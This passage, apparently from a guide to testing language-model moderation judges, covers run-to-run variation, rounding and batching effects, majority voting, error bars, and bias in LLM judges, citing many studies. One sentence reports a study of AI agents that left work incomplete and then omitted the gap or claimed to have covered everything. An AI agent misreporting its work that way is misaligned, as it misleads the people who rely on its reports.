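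The 80 texts differ in wording but don't give 80 different answers, since Queens, for example, is in New York City. At temperature zero, a verdict changes only if rounding reverses the order of the top two tokens at a point that affects the verdict. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how close the two tokens' scores have to be for such a reversal. They had a very small model make 32,640 next-token predictions, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, and in all of them the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart. If there were only two candidates, a gap of 0.05 would mean probabilities of about 51 and 49 percent. When they ran the texts alone a second time, nothing changed.

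The number format makes a large difference. In another comparison by the same researchers, 32-bit numbers produced no changes, one 16-bit format produced 45, and bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format in common use, produced 320. With bfloat16, the gap between the top two scores moved by 0.375 or more in about one prediction in a thousand, which is enough to overturn a lead of about 59 percent to 41.

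The effect of text length was less predictable. With texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect on the scores. With texts of 384 tokens, more than half of the predictions shifted slightly in batches of 8 or 16, but none did in batches of 32. A tester who checks repeatability on a single post could therefore get identical scores every time, yet see scores vary on a slightly longer or shorter post.

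Repeats on the same afternoon may also miss changes that appear over several days. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a test of how well models read diagrams, reports results from identical temperature-zero requests sent a few days apart. The outcome changed for 78 of 534 pairs of grid diagrams and for none of 200 simpler images. The changes tended to go in one direction. Random rounding should push outcomes both ways, so something in the service may have changed between the two dates.

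### Why borderline posts change most

In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues ran test questions 50 times alongside randomly chosen other questions, using several small open models and four types of chip, and recorded how much each candidate token's probability changed. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly (the abstract gives the range as 0.1 to 0.9), while those near 0 or 1 changed negligibly. The pattern was much the same for every model and chip.

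The scores moved by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities did not, because softmax turns the same change in scores into a smaller change in probability when the probability is already close to 0 or 100 percent. If rounding widens the gap between the scores for "remove" and "allow" by 0.1, a 70 percent probability of "remove" rises to about 72 percent, while a 99 percent probability rises only to about 99.1 percent.

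Sampling and rounding make little difference for a clear insult that the model would remove with 99.9 percent probability. But for "Love you, you mad [slur]", the probabilities might be 55 percent for "remove" and 45 percent for "allow". At temperature 1, sampling alone would produce a flip rate near 45 percent, and rounding would raise or lower it by a couple of points.

At temperature zero, a one-word verdict is at risk only when the top tokens are nearly tied, a much narrower range than 0.2 to 0.8. A post at 70 percent "remove" will almost always keep that verdict, because a shift of a few points does not change which token is most likely. If the model reasons first, though, a near-tie anywhere in the reasoning can lead it to a different conclusion.

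High flip rates should therefore occur mostly on posts that are borderline for the model, which need not be the posts that the panel marked indeterminate. A model may give different answers about a history lesson that all five labellers allowed, or consistently remove a joke that the panel marked indeterminate.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could tell how sensitive a model is from a single run by reading the token probabilities instead of repeating the request. This would work well for one-word verdicts, but Didenko and colleagues say that commercial services rarely reveal those probabilities. Also, when a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final word is a poor measure of how close the decision was.

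### How often verdicts change

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured self-agreement on a task with two possible verdicts. Three open models judged whether each of about 5,200 news summaries was consistent with its source article. Each model judged every summary three times, using the same prompt at temperature 0.6.

| Model | Alpha over three runs | Accuracy, single run (mean) | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
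|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If a model called half of the summaries inconsistent, two of its runs would disagree on about a third of all the summaries at an alpha of 0.33, and on about a tenth at an alpha of 0.79. The accuracy in the table is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries. For the slur rule, this would be the average of the share of forbidden posts the model removes and the share of allowed posts it leaves up.

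Taking the majority of three runs improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over an average single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier's results also suggest that turning sampling off made the verdicts repeatable but no more accurate. They conclude that it hurt performance, but the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the typical variation between single runs. The majority did better than the runs without sampling for all three models. One possible reason is that a majority draws on several lines of reasoning, while a model with sampling turned off follows only one.

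Didenko and colleagues cite Miller, who argues that measuring at temperature zero can turn random variation into a fixed bias. For example, a model that leans towards "remove" and answers in one word gets the birthday greeting wrong every time at temperature zero. But on ten posts where the model gives the right verdict a 70 percent probability, temperature zero raises the number it gets right from about seven to ten. Temperature zero can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on which kind of post is more common.

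Yagubyan repeated each question far more often. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair, at temperature 1, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. The mean flip rate was 13.6 percent, but few questions were close to that average. The median was 4 percent for one model and 6 percent for the other, and each model had eight questions with flip rates above 20 percent. The highest was 56 percent, on a question where the most common of the three possible outcomes occurred in only 22 of the 50 trials.

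Some of these flips come from the order of the answers rather than from rerunning an identical request. Yagubyan shuffled the two answers between trials, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever came first. A model that always chose the first answer would flip in about half of the trials, even with no randomness in its output. A moderation model judges one post at a time, so this part of the flip rate does not apply to it. The pairs were also deliberately close in quality, so they resemble borderline posts more than ordinary ones.

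At temperature zero, with ten trials per question, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 questions, and its flip rate on one of them was 50 percent. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to rounding and batching, but if these trials also shuffled the answers, as the main experiment did, the changing order could explain much of it.

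Yagubyan then asked how many trials it takes to recover a model's usual verdict. For each number of trials from 1 to 50, a computer repeatedly drew that many at random from the 50 and checked whether their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6 percent of the time. Three trials were enough for 90 percent on average, and 11 for 95 percent. For the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10 percent, reaching 90 percent took 15 trials, and 50 were not enough for 95 percent. (The abstract gives 15 as the number for 95 percent, but the detailed results do not support that.)

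The target here is the model's own majority answer, which may be wrong. The curve also averages over these particular questions, so a tester cannot assume 11 is the right number for a slur rule. The number needed depends on how evenly a model is split on each post.

### Newer models and moderation

Both studies used small or older models, and newer figures from moderation are mostly better. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, on labelling 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Each model labelled every tweet three times at temperature 1 under each of 12 versions of the task. The median agreement between the three runs was 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. The exception was the small Llama 3.1 8B, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.80 depending on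 the version of the task. The models agreed much less with the majority of human labellers, with a median kappa of 0.54.

Models from late 2026 still change some verdicts when they receive the same cases again. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reports that language models, including GPT-6 Astra, changed 4.0 to 8.6 percent of their verdicts on whether requests were harmful.

Figures from other kinds of judgement vary more. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged how persuasive Reddit replies were. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 89.8 percent of the replies, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so on 58.5 percent. The much older GPT-4o-mini was slightly steadier than GPT-5.5, so a newer model is not necessarily more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports alphas of 0.93 to 0.98 for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on comparisons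 between two answers. Lowering the temperature does not always make verdicts more consistent. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V4 Pro had a kappa of about 0.77 to 0.80 between runs at every temperature tested from 0 to 1.

The most reassuring result is in *BELLS-O*, where Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran moderation systems, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, five times each on 1,400 harmful and harmless requests and on a second set of model replies. They call the variation between runs negligible, because accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.74 percentage points. But they deliberately left out borderline requests, where answers are most likely to change between runs.

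Their measure would also miss many verdicts that change between runs. Suppose a model decided 140 of the 1,400 requests by tossing a coin. Changes from right to wrong would largely offset changes from wrong to right, so the number of correct verdicts would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only about 6, or 0.4 percentage points. A tenth of the verdicts could therefore be random while the accuracy looked almost constant.

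A model's total score can stay steady across runs while many of its individual answers change. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Fable 5.2 tried to identify who or what had written 1,240 Reddit comments. The model's accuracy over five runs ranged from 29.9 to 31.1 percent, but it gave the same answer in all five runs for only 32.6 percent of the comments. Most of the changes were from one wrong answer to another, and only 11.8 percent of comments got a mixture of right and wrong answers. In moderation with two possible verdicts, every change on a post with a settled label turns a right verdict into a wrong one or the reverse. The tester therefore needs to save the verdict on every post in every run, as well as each run's total.

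## How many repeats and how many cases to test

Suppose a model judges the history lesson ten times and returns "allow" every time. A model that removes the post 5 percent of the time would still produce this result with a probability of 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so ten matching runs can't distinguish it from a model that never removes the post.

A more useful figure is the highest dissent rate that is still plausible after the runs. If the true rate is d, the chance of seeing no dissent in n runs is (1 − d)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for d gives:

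upper 95% bound on the dissent rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 26 percent for ten runs, 5.8 percent for 50 runs, and 3 percent for 100 runs. With 50 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same answer.

A label can imply more consistency than ten runs can establish. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "0.99-answer consistency" for at least nine matching answers out of ten. A model that gives its usual answer 99 percent of the time will almost always pass this test, but a model that gives it only 90 percent of the time still has a 74 percent chance of passing.

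The average dissent rate over many cases is much easier to measure than the rate for a single case. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents that had left work incomplete admitted the gap, left it out or claimed to have covered everything. It judged each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts matched in 705 of them. For any one of those 705, a dissent rate as high as 31 percent is still plausible. Across all 774 cases, 97.7 percent of verdicts matched the majority for their case, so the average dissent rate was about 2.3 percent.

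### Caching and model updates

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and that the model doesn't change. Caching breaks the first assumption. Some software stores a model's response and returns it when it gets the same request again, so a hundred apparent runs may be one run and 99 copies. Pinhanez and colleagues tested only open models partly because commercial services might do this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model judged 82 items twice, and the researchers bypassed the response cache the second time. The two sets of verdicts agreed on 71 items, whereas they would have agreed on all 82 if the second set had come from the cache.

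Updates break the second assumption, and providers don't always announce them. Waibl and colleagues compared their moderation results with a run from about six months earlier and found that GPT-5.2's detection rate for harmful requests had fallen by 4.3 percentage points. They could not identify the cause. They conclude that "a pinned model identifier does not pin the serving stack" (the hardware and software that run the model).

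A tester should turn off any response cache and save the model version that the service returns with each verdict. Spreading the runs over several days also helps, because runs sent close together may share the same server conditions. Even then, the bound applies only to the period of the test.

### Two sources of error in a test score

For a whole test set, the tester usually wants to know the model's accuracy and how far the measured figure might be from the true one. A test set might contain 240 posts, all with settled labels. The model's probability of judging a post correctly varies by post, perhaps 99 percent for a plain insult and 30 percent for the birthday greeting. The measured accuracy depends partly on chance variation between runs and partly on which 240 posts the tester chose.

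Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error. For n cases with K runs each:

variance of the measured accuracy = (between-case variance) / n + (within-case variance) / (n × K)

The between-case variance measures how much the probability of a correct verdict differs from post to post. The within-case variance is the average of p × (1 − p), where p is that probability for a given post. This product is zero for a post the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model is right half the time. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy.

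Suppose the between-case variance is 0.09 and the within-case variance is 0.05. These values would fit a model that is right about 83 percent of the time and gives different verdicts in two runs for 10 percent of posts.

| Posts | Runs per post | Total verdicts | Standard error for similar posts | Standard error for these posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |
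| 240 | 3 | 720 | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 240 | 10 | 2,400 | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 2,400 | 1 | 2,400 | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |

Running each of the 240 posts ten times instead of once reduces the error for similar posts from 2.4 points to 2.0. Running 2,400 different posts once each produces the same number of verdicts but reduces the error to 0.8 points. Even unlimited runs on the 240 posts would leave an error of 1.9 points, because repeating a post doesn't show how the model handles posts outside the test set.

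The last column applies only if the tester has no interest in posts outside the test set. *New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". A platform needs generalized accuracy because its users will write new posts. For this test set, the wider population has the same artificial mix of insults, quotations and greetings. The formula somewhat overstates the error because the tester fixed the number of posts of each kind instead of leaving it to chance.

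Two tests with the same accuracy can differ in how much of the variance comes from repeated runs and how much comes from differences between problems. NIST reports that a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem, but more between problems, than results on the logic task. Extra runs would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic task.

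A tester can estimate both variances from a small pilot. If each verdict is scored as right or wrong, the within-case variance is half the share of cases on which two runs disagree. The between-case variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy) minus the within-case variance. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that two or three runs per case are enough for a rough estimate.

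### Choosing between more runs and more posts

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and estimated how much repetition could narrow the confidence interval. Unlimited runs would narrow it by at most 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the most variable one. The gain is small because, on average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80 percent of the problems. They used a temperature of 0.3. At a higher temperature, results would probably vary more between runs, so repetition would help more.

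*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of using a fixed number of model calls on multiple-choice questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used new questions first and new prompt wordings once the questions ran out. In a separate test of safety ratings, differences between repeats were large for single replies but contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance of the average. Most of that variance came from the choice of judging model.

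Rankings of models can also stay the same while individual verdicts change. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the answers of ten models with reference answers, ten times at temperature zero. About 5 percent of its verdicts flipped overall, and about 40 percent flipped on the comparisons where it changed its verdict at least once, but the same models made the top three and the top five in every run. Stability varied widely between judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13 percent of its verdicts on one set of prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5 to 10 percent. The Claude Sonnet judges also changed their own top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

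These results favour new cases over repeats, but new cases also cost more. Each post in the slur test needs five labellers and perhaps an adjudicator, while another run needs only a call to the model. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs per case that minimizes the error on a fixed budget:

best K = √[(within-case variance × cost of a case) / (between-case variance × cost of a run)]

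If a labelled post costs $10 and a run costs one cent, the variances above give a best K of about 24, but a much smaller K gives almost the same precision. With $2,400 to spend, the standard error is 2.4 points with one run per post, 2.1 with three, and just under 2.0 with 24. If a labelled post costs only as much as ten runs, the best K is about two. If the platform already has thousands of suitable labelled posts, it should use as many as it can and run each one once.

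When labels are expensive, a few runs per post are worthwhile for estimating overall accuracy, and any remaining money should go towards more posts. Many runs are worthwhile when the tester wants to know how the model handles a particular post, such as whether it treats two people who write the same greeting alike.

Repeated runs also help when the tester compares two models or two prompts on the same posts. If both models find the same posts hard, much of the between-case variance cancels when the tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each post. Run-to-run variation doesn't cancel, because the models' runs vary independently. Suppose both models have the variances above and their probabilities of a correct verdict have a correlation of 0.9 across posts. If each model judges the same 240 posts once, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. Ten runs per post halve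 it to 1.1 points. With one run per post but a different 240 posts for each model, it would be 3.4 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run variation is typically the larger part of the error in paired comparisons. On a test of 164 programming tasks, pairing results and averaging over repeated runs reduced the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Detecting small differences can still require many cases. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80 percent of the time takes about 969 questions if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, even with no run-to-run variation.

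### Related posts and small groups

The simplest way to get a correct standard error from repeated runs is to average the runs for each post first, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Ten runs on each of 240 posts give 2,400 verdicts but only 240 averages. Treating the verdicts as if they came from 2,400 different posts gives a standard error of 0.8 points, when the correct figure for similar posts is 2.0. Miller warns against this pooling because answers to the same question are not independent. In the programming test by Zhou and colleagues, pooling made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

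The same problem arises when posts are variants of one another. A tester might write 60 original posts and make four versions of each by changing the names, the place or the spelling. If the model misreads one version, it will probably misread the others, so the 240 posts contain less information than 240 unrelated ones. Didenko and colleagues give a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish for how much this inflates the variance:

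design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two cases from the same group. With four versions in each group and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5. The 240 posts then give as much information as 240 / 2.5 = 96 unrelated posts, and the standard error with one run per post rises from 2.4 points to 3.8.

Miller's clustered standard error makes the correction without a separate estimate of the correlation. For each original, the tester subtracts the overall accuracy from each version's score, adds up the differences, and squares the sum. The tester then adds up these squares, takes the square root of the total, and divides it by the number of posts to get the standard error. If the overall accuracy is 83 percent and the model gets all four versions of a post wrong, the differences add up to −3.32, which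 adds about 11 to the total when squared. If it gets three right and one wrong, the differences add up to −0.32, which adds only about 0.1.

The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. In one of the sets Waibl and colleagues used to test safety filters, all the attacks were based on just ten harmful requests, which gave a design effect of about 53. The correction is unreliable with few groups, and Didenko and colleagues cite about 50 as the usual minimum. Sixty original posts would just meet that minimum for the whole test set, but the ten for each kind of post would be too few.

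The usual confidence interval can be unreliable for small groups of posts, even when the posts are unrelated. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. The slur test has only 40 posts of each kind, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this method gives inadequate estimates of uncertainty for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

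If a model judges all 40 history posts correctly in one run each, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's accuracy were certain. But the zero-dissent bound, applied to posts instead of runs, shows that an error rate as high as 7.2 percent is still plausible. If the model judges 36 of the 40 correctly, the usual interval is 81 to 99 percent. The Wilson interval, which handles small samples better, is 77 to 96 percent.

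Waibl and colleagues used Wilson intervals because several of their systems never flagged a harmless request. For a system with no false alarms on 300 harmless requests, the interval still included false alarm rates up to 1.3 percent. They point out that narrowing the interval would require more requests, not more repetitions of the same ones. The number of cases a platform needs before it relies on a model also depends on how many errors the platform will accept.

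### What temperature zero does to the error

Miller shows that setting the temperature to zero may only move run-to-run variation into the between-case part of the formula, where extra runs can't reduce it.

Suppose a model answers in one word, and its probability of a correct verdict at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across posts. The between-case variance is then 1/12 and the within-case variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gets a post right if that probability was above 50 percent and always wrong if it was below. The within-case variance disappears, but the between-case variance rises to 1/4, so the total for a single run stays the same.

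At temperature 1, two runs per post cut the variance of the measured accuracy by a third compared with a single run, four cut it by half, and unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds. At temperature zero, extra runs don't reduce the variance. With 240 posts, the standard error is 2.0 points for ten runs per post at temperature 1, and 3.2 points at temperature zero however many runs the tester does.

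Lowering the temperature can also change the accuracy itself. In Miller's other example, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from one third to 100 percent. The expected accuracy is 67 percent at temperature 1 and 75 percent at temperature zero. A tester who measured at zero to get a steadier figure would therefore overstate the accuracy of a model that the platform runs at temperature 1. If the platform will run the model at zero, the tester should measure it at zero too.

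For one-word verdicts, Miller recommends using token probabilities where available, which removes the within-case variance without changing the temperature. Otherwise, the tester has to average several runs.

### Majority voting

A platform can also use repeated runs to decide what happens to a post, by taking the verdict that most of them return. An odd number of runs avoids ties between the two verdicts. With 11 runs, a majority means at least six matching verdicts. If the runs are independent and there are only two possible verdicts, the chance of a correct decision changes as follows:

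| Single run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 30% | 22% | 8% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes the model's more frequent answer even more likely. If the model judges a post correctly in 70 percent of runs, the vote is correct 92 percent of the time, but if it judges a post correctly in only 40 percent of runs, the vote is correct 25 percent of the time. The model allows the birthday greeting in only 30 percent of runs, so a vote would allow it 8 percent of the time.

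The effect of voting on overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of posts. If the model is right 70 percent of the time on each of ten posts and 40 percent of the time on each of another ten, voting raises average accuracy from 55 to 58 percent. If there are twenty of the harder posts instead of ten, voting lowers the average from 50 to 47 percent.

Wang points out that averaging scores across runs leaves the expected accuracy unchanged, but taking a majority vote changes it. If the platform will use one run per post, the tester should score each run separately and average the scores, because a vote would measure a different system. If the platform will take a majority vote of 11 calls, each set of 11 counts as one run in the variance formula, so testing every post three times takes 33 calls per post.

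The platform can make fewer calls by stopping as soon as six verdicts match, which takes six or seven calls for a clear insult. Even those repeats would not change the verdict on most posts. In the test with 774 cases, a vote among all eight verdicts would have overturned the verdict from a single call only 2.3 percent of the time.

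## What a model's agreement with itself cannot show

A filter that removes every post containing [slur] agrees with itself perfectly, but it also removes all 120 test posts that the rule clearly allows, including every post that quotes the slur to condemn it.

Correcting for chance agreement with kappa does not expose the problem. Between two runs of the filter on this test set, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100 percent, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the tester adds posts without the word, the filter allows them every time and kappa becomes 1, its maximum.

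### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Suppose a post has a settled label and a model gets it wrong with probability p. If the tester runs the model twice and the first verdict is wrong, the second run either repeats the mistake or corrects it. The error rate therefore splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The repeated error, p², is the chance that both runs are wrong. The varying error, p(1 − p), is the chance that the first run is wrong and the second is right. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) use this split in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* to study how well models rank their own solutions.

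Rerunning a model on the same case reveals only errors that vary from run to run. If the rule has two possible labels and each independent run is wrong with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 42 percent both for a model that is wrong 30 percent of the time and for one that is wrong 70 percent of the time.

| Post and system | Wrong verdicts (p) | Repeated error | Varying error | Two runs disagree |
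|---|---|---|---|---|
| History lesson, model | 30% | 9% | 21% | 42% |
| Birthday greeting, model | 70% | 49% | 21% | 42% |
| Condemnation, filter | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Insult, filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The split also works for averages over a test set. If a model is right about 83 percent of the time and gives different verdicts in two runs on 10 percent of posts, then 5 of its 17 percentage points of error vary between runs and 12 repeat. A tester with only the reruns would see the 10 percent disagreement, which is compatible with any error rate from about 5 to about 95 percent.

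Buvanesh and colleagues measured both parts for two small open models on maths, programming and puzzles. They counted an error whenever a model scored a wrong solution at least as high as a right one, and repeated each scoring procedure 20 times to estimate p for each pair. When they averaged more scores per solution, the varying error generally shrank, while the repeated error fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that with enough scoring, repeated error would make up 91 to 99 percent of the remaining error. Those shares may be quite different for a content rule.

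Statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates without labels by comparing independent raters. If nine of ten people remove a post and one allows it, the one who allowed it has probably made a mistake. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested whether ten runs of one model can stand in for ten people. Seven open models made 52,500 judgements about whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. On the more balanced of two question sets, the runs were so strongly correlated that ten of them carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

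The standard method treats the runs as independent, so it counted repeated errors as evidence of accuracy. It underestimated the total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, by a median of 31 points. A version that allowed for correlation between runs did better, but still underestimated the total in 26 of the 42.

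Even the improved method works only if the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The slur filter fails the equivalent condition, because it removes allowed posts exactly as often as forbidden ones. In the seven combinations where a model failed the condition, the estimated share of correct answers was off by 27 points on average. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the human labels for a tenth of the items, the error fell to 4 points. Even a few labels supplied information that reruns could not, although the benefit is exaggerated because they chose a labelled sample with the same balance of right and wrong answers as the full set.

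A second model can also reveal a consistent bias that reruns miss. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much across three judging models as across ten runs of one model. On the faithfulness measure, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini 0.823. At least one average must be wrong, but rerunning either model would not show which. Yagubyan lists four sources of unreliability in such judgements: random variation within a model, consistent biases, sensitivity to wording and temperature, and disagreement between models. Reruns of one prompt measure only the random variation.

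### Consistent models with a strong bias

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes looked for models that were both consistent and biased. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgements, all at temperature zero, from 21 models from nine providers. The models compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons judged by human experts, JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

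The researchers measured consistency by running each comparison three to five times with caching turned off. They measured bias by showing each pair in both orders. A model with no preference for a position would choose the answer shown first half of the time, so the bias score is how far the model's actual rate is from one half.

Sixteen models took both tests, and two of them combined self-agreement above 0.95 with a bias above 0.10 on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of all, at 0.992, but its bias was 0.192, meaning one position won about 69 percent of the time. Its verdicts on JudgeBench had a kappa of only 0.289 with the correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a self-agreement of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

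Norman and colleagues call this combination the "consistency-bias paradox", but it is easy to explain. A model that always chose the first answer would have perfect self-agreement and the maximum bias of 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro had self-agreement of 0.977 and a bias of only 0.038, so high self-agreement is not a sign of bias. A moderation model doesn't choose between a first and second answer, but it can favour removal just as consistently.

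They also compared the models' verdicts with the human ones. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, matched the human verdict 84.9 percent of the time but had a kappa of 0.51, a gap of about 34 points. Correcting for chance cannot explain the whole gap. The researchers put chance agreement at about one third, because the possible verdicts are A, B and tie, and at that level 84.9 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The raw agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa includes them, which probably widens the gap. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap averaged about 10 points.

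A model's ranking also depended on the kind of judgement. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record correct answers.

From these results, Norman and colleagues drew up a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" with five steps:

1. Report kappa or alpha alongside raw agreement with the labels, and treat it as the main figure.
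2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Measure self-agreement over at least three runs at temperature zero, with caching turned off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one labelled by preference and one by correctness.
5. If self-agreement is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the model reliable.

For the slur rule, the tester can measure the rates of false removals and missed violations instead of position bias. The tester should also do the reruns at the temperature the platform uses, which may not be zero.

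### Reliability figures that describe the test set

Some reliability statistics can be calculated without rerunning the model or labeling the correct answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) examined three that come from research on exams for people. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, and so knew which claims each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present or absent, and returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers.

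One of the statistics, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient or KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × [1 − (sum of the item variances) / (variance of the total scores)]

K is the number of items. An item's variance is q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers marked as containing that item's claim. If answers that contain one claim tend to contain the others, the total scores spread out and KR-20 rises. No term in the formula measures whether the marks are correct.

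KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones, so the coefficient mostly describes the answers rather than the model's reliability. The model erred far more often on absent claims, accepting 10.4 percent of them, than on present claims, of which it rejected 0.1 percent.

The match between the two coefficients is partly a coincidence. Random errors at the model's own rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the model's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised it again. Zhu also simulated test sets in which the judge always got 4.72 percent of the claims wrong, as Claude Haiku 4.5 had. Changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A platform could have the same problem if it split the slur rule into a checklist of items such as "the post quotes someone else" and "the post addresses a member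 of the group".

The other two statistics look like measures of accuracy but gave low scores even to error-free verdicts. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark, and was 0.54 to 0.68. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates whether a pass or fail reflects how the answer would do on a much wider set of checklist items, and was 0.75 to 0.85. Zhu recommends publishing each coefficient next to its value for error-free labels, and gives a table matching questions to measures, simplified here:

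| Question | Measure that answers it | What it requires | Tempting substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the model's pass or fail correct? | Accuracy against correct labels | Labels | Dependability index or Livingston-Lewis accuracy |
| Where does the model err, and in which direction? | False acceptance and false rejection rates for each item | Labels | One reliability coefficient for the whole checklist |
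| Do the verdicts depend on how the instruction is worded? | Variation between wordings | Several wordings | Agreement between reruns of one prompt |
| Do the checklist items rank the answers consistently? | KR-20 | Neither | KR-20 read as a property of the model |
| Would a pass or fail survive a different set of items? | Livingston-Lewis consistency and accuracy | Neither | Accuracy on the items actually used |

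The numbers come from one model and one artificial test set, but the formulas would have the same limits with any other model.

### The argument over repeated samples

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, make the strongest case for measuring reliability with repeated samples. They object to testing a model once at temperature zero and treating the result as its judgement, because the output is still only one of the answers the model could have given, and the setting hides how likely the others were. They call this "fixed randomness". In one of their examples, a model evaluating another model's content moderation misses poor performance by chance.

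They had three small open models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times per question at each of several temperatures. They then measured consistency with a coefficient called McDonald's omega, which has a simple form if errors in different runs are unrelated:

omega = (sum of the loadings)² / [(sum of the loadings)² + sum of the error variances]

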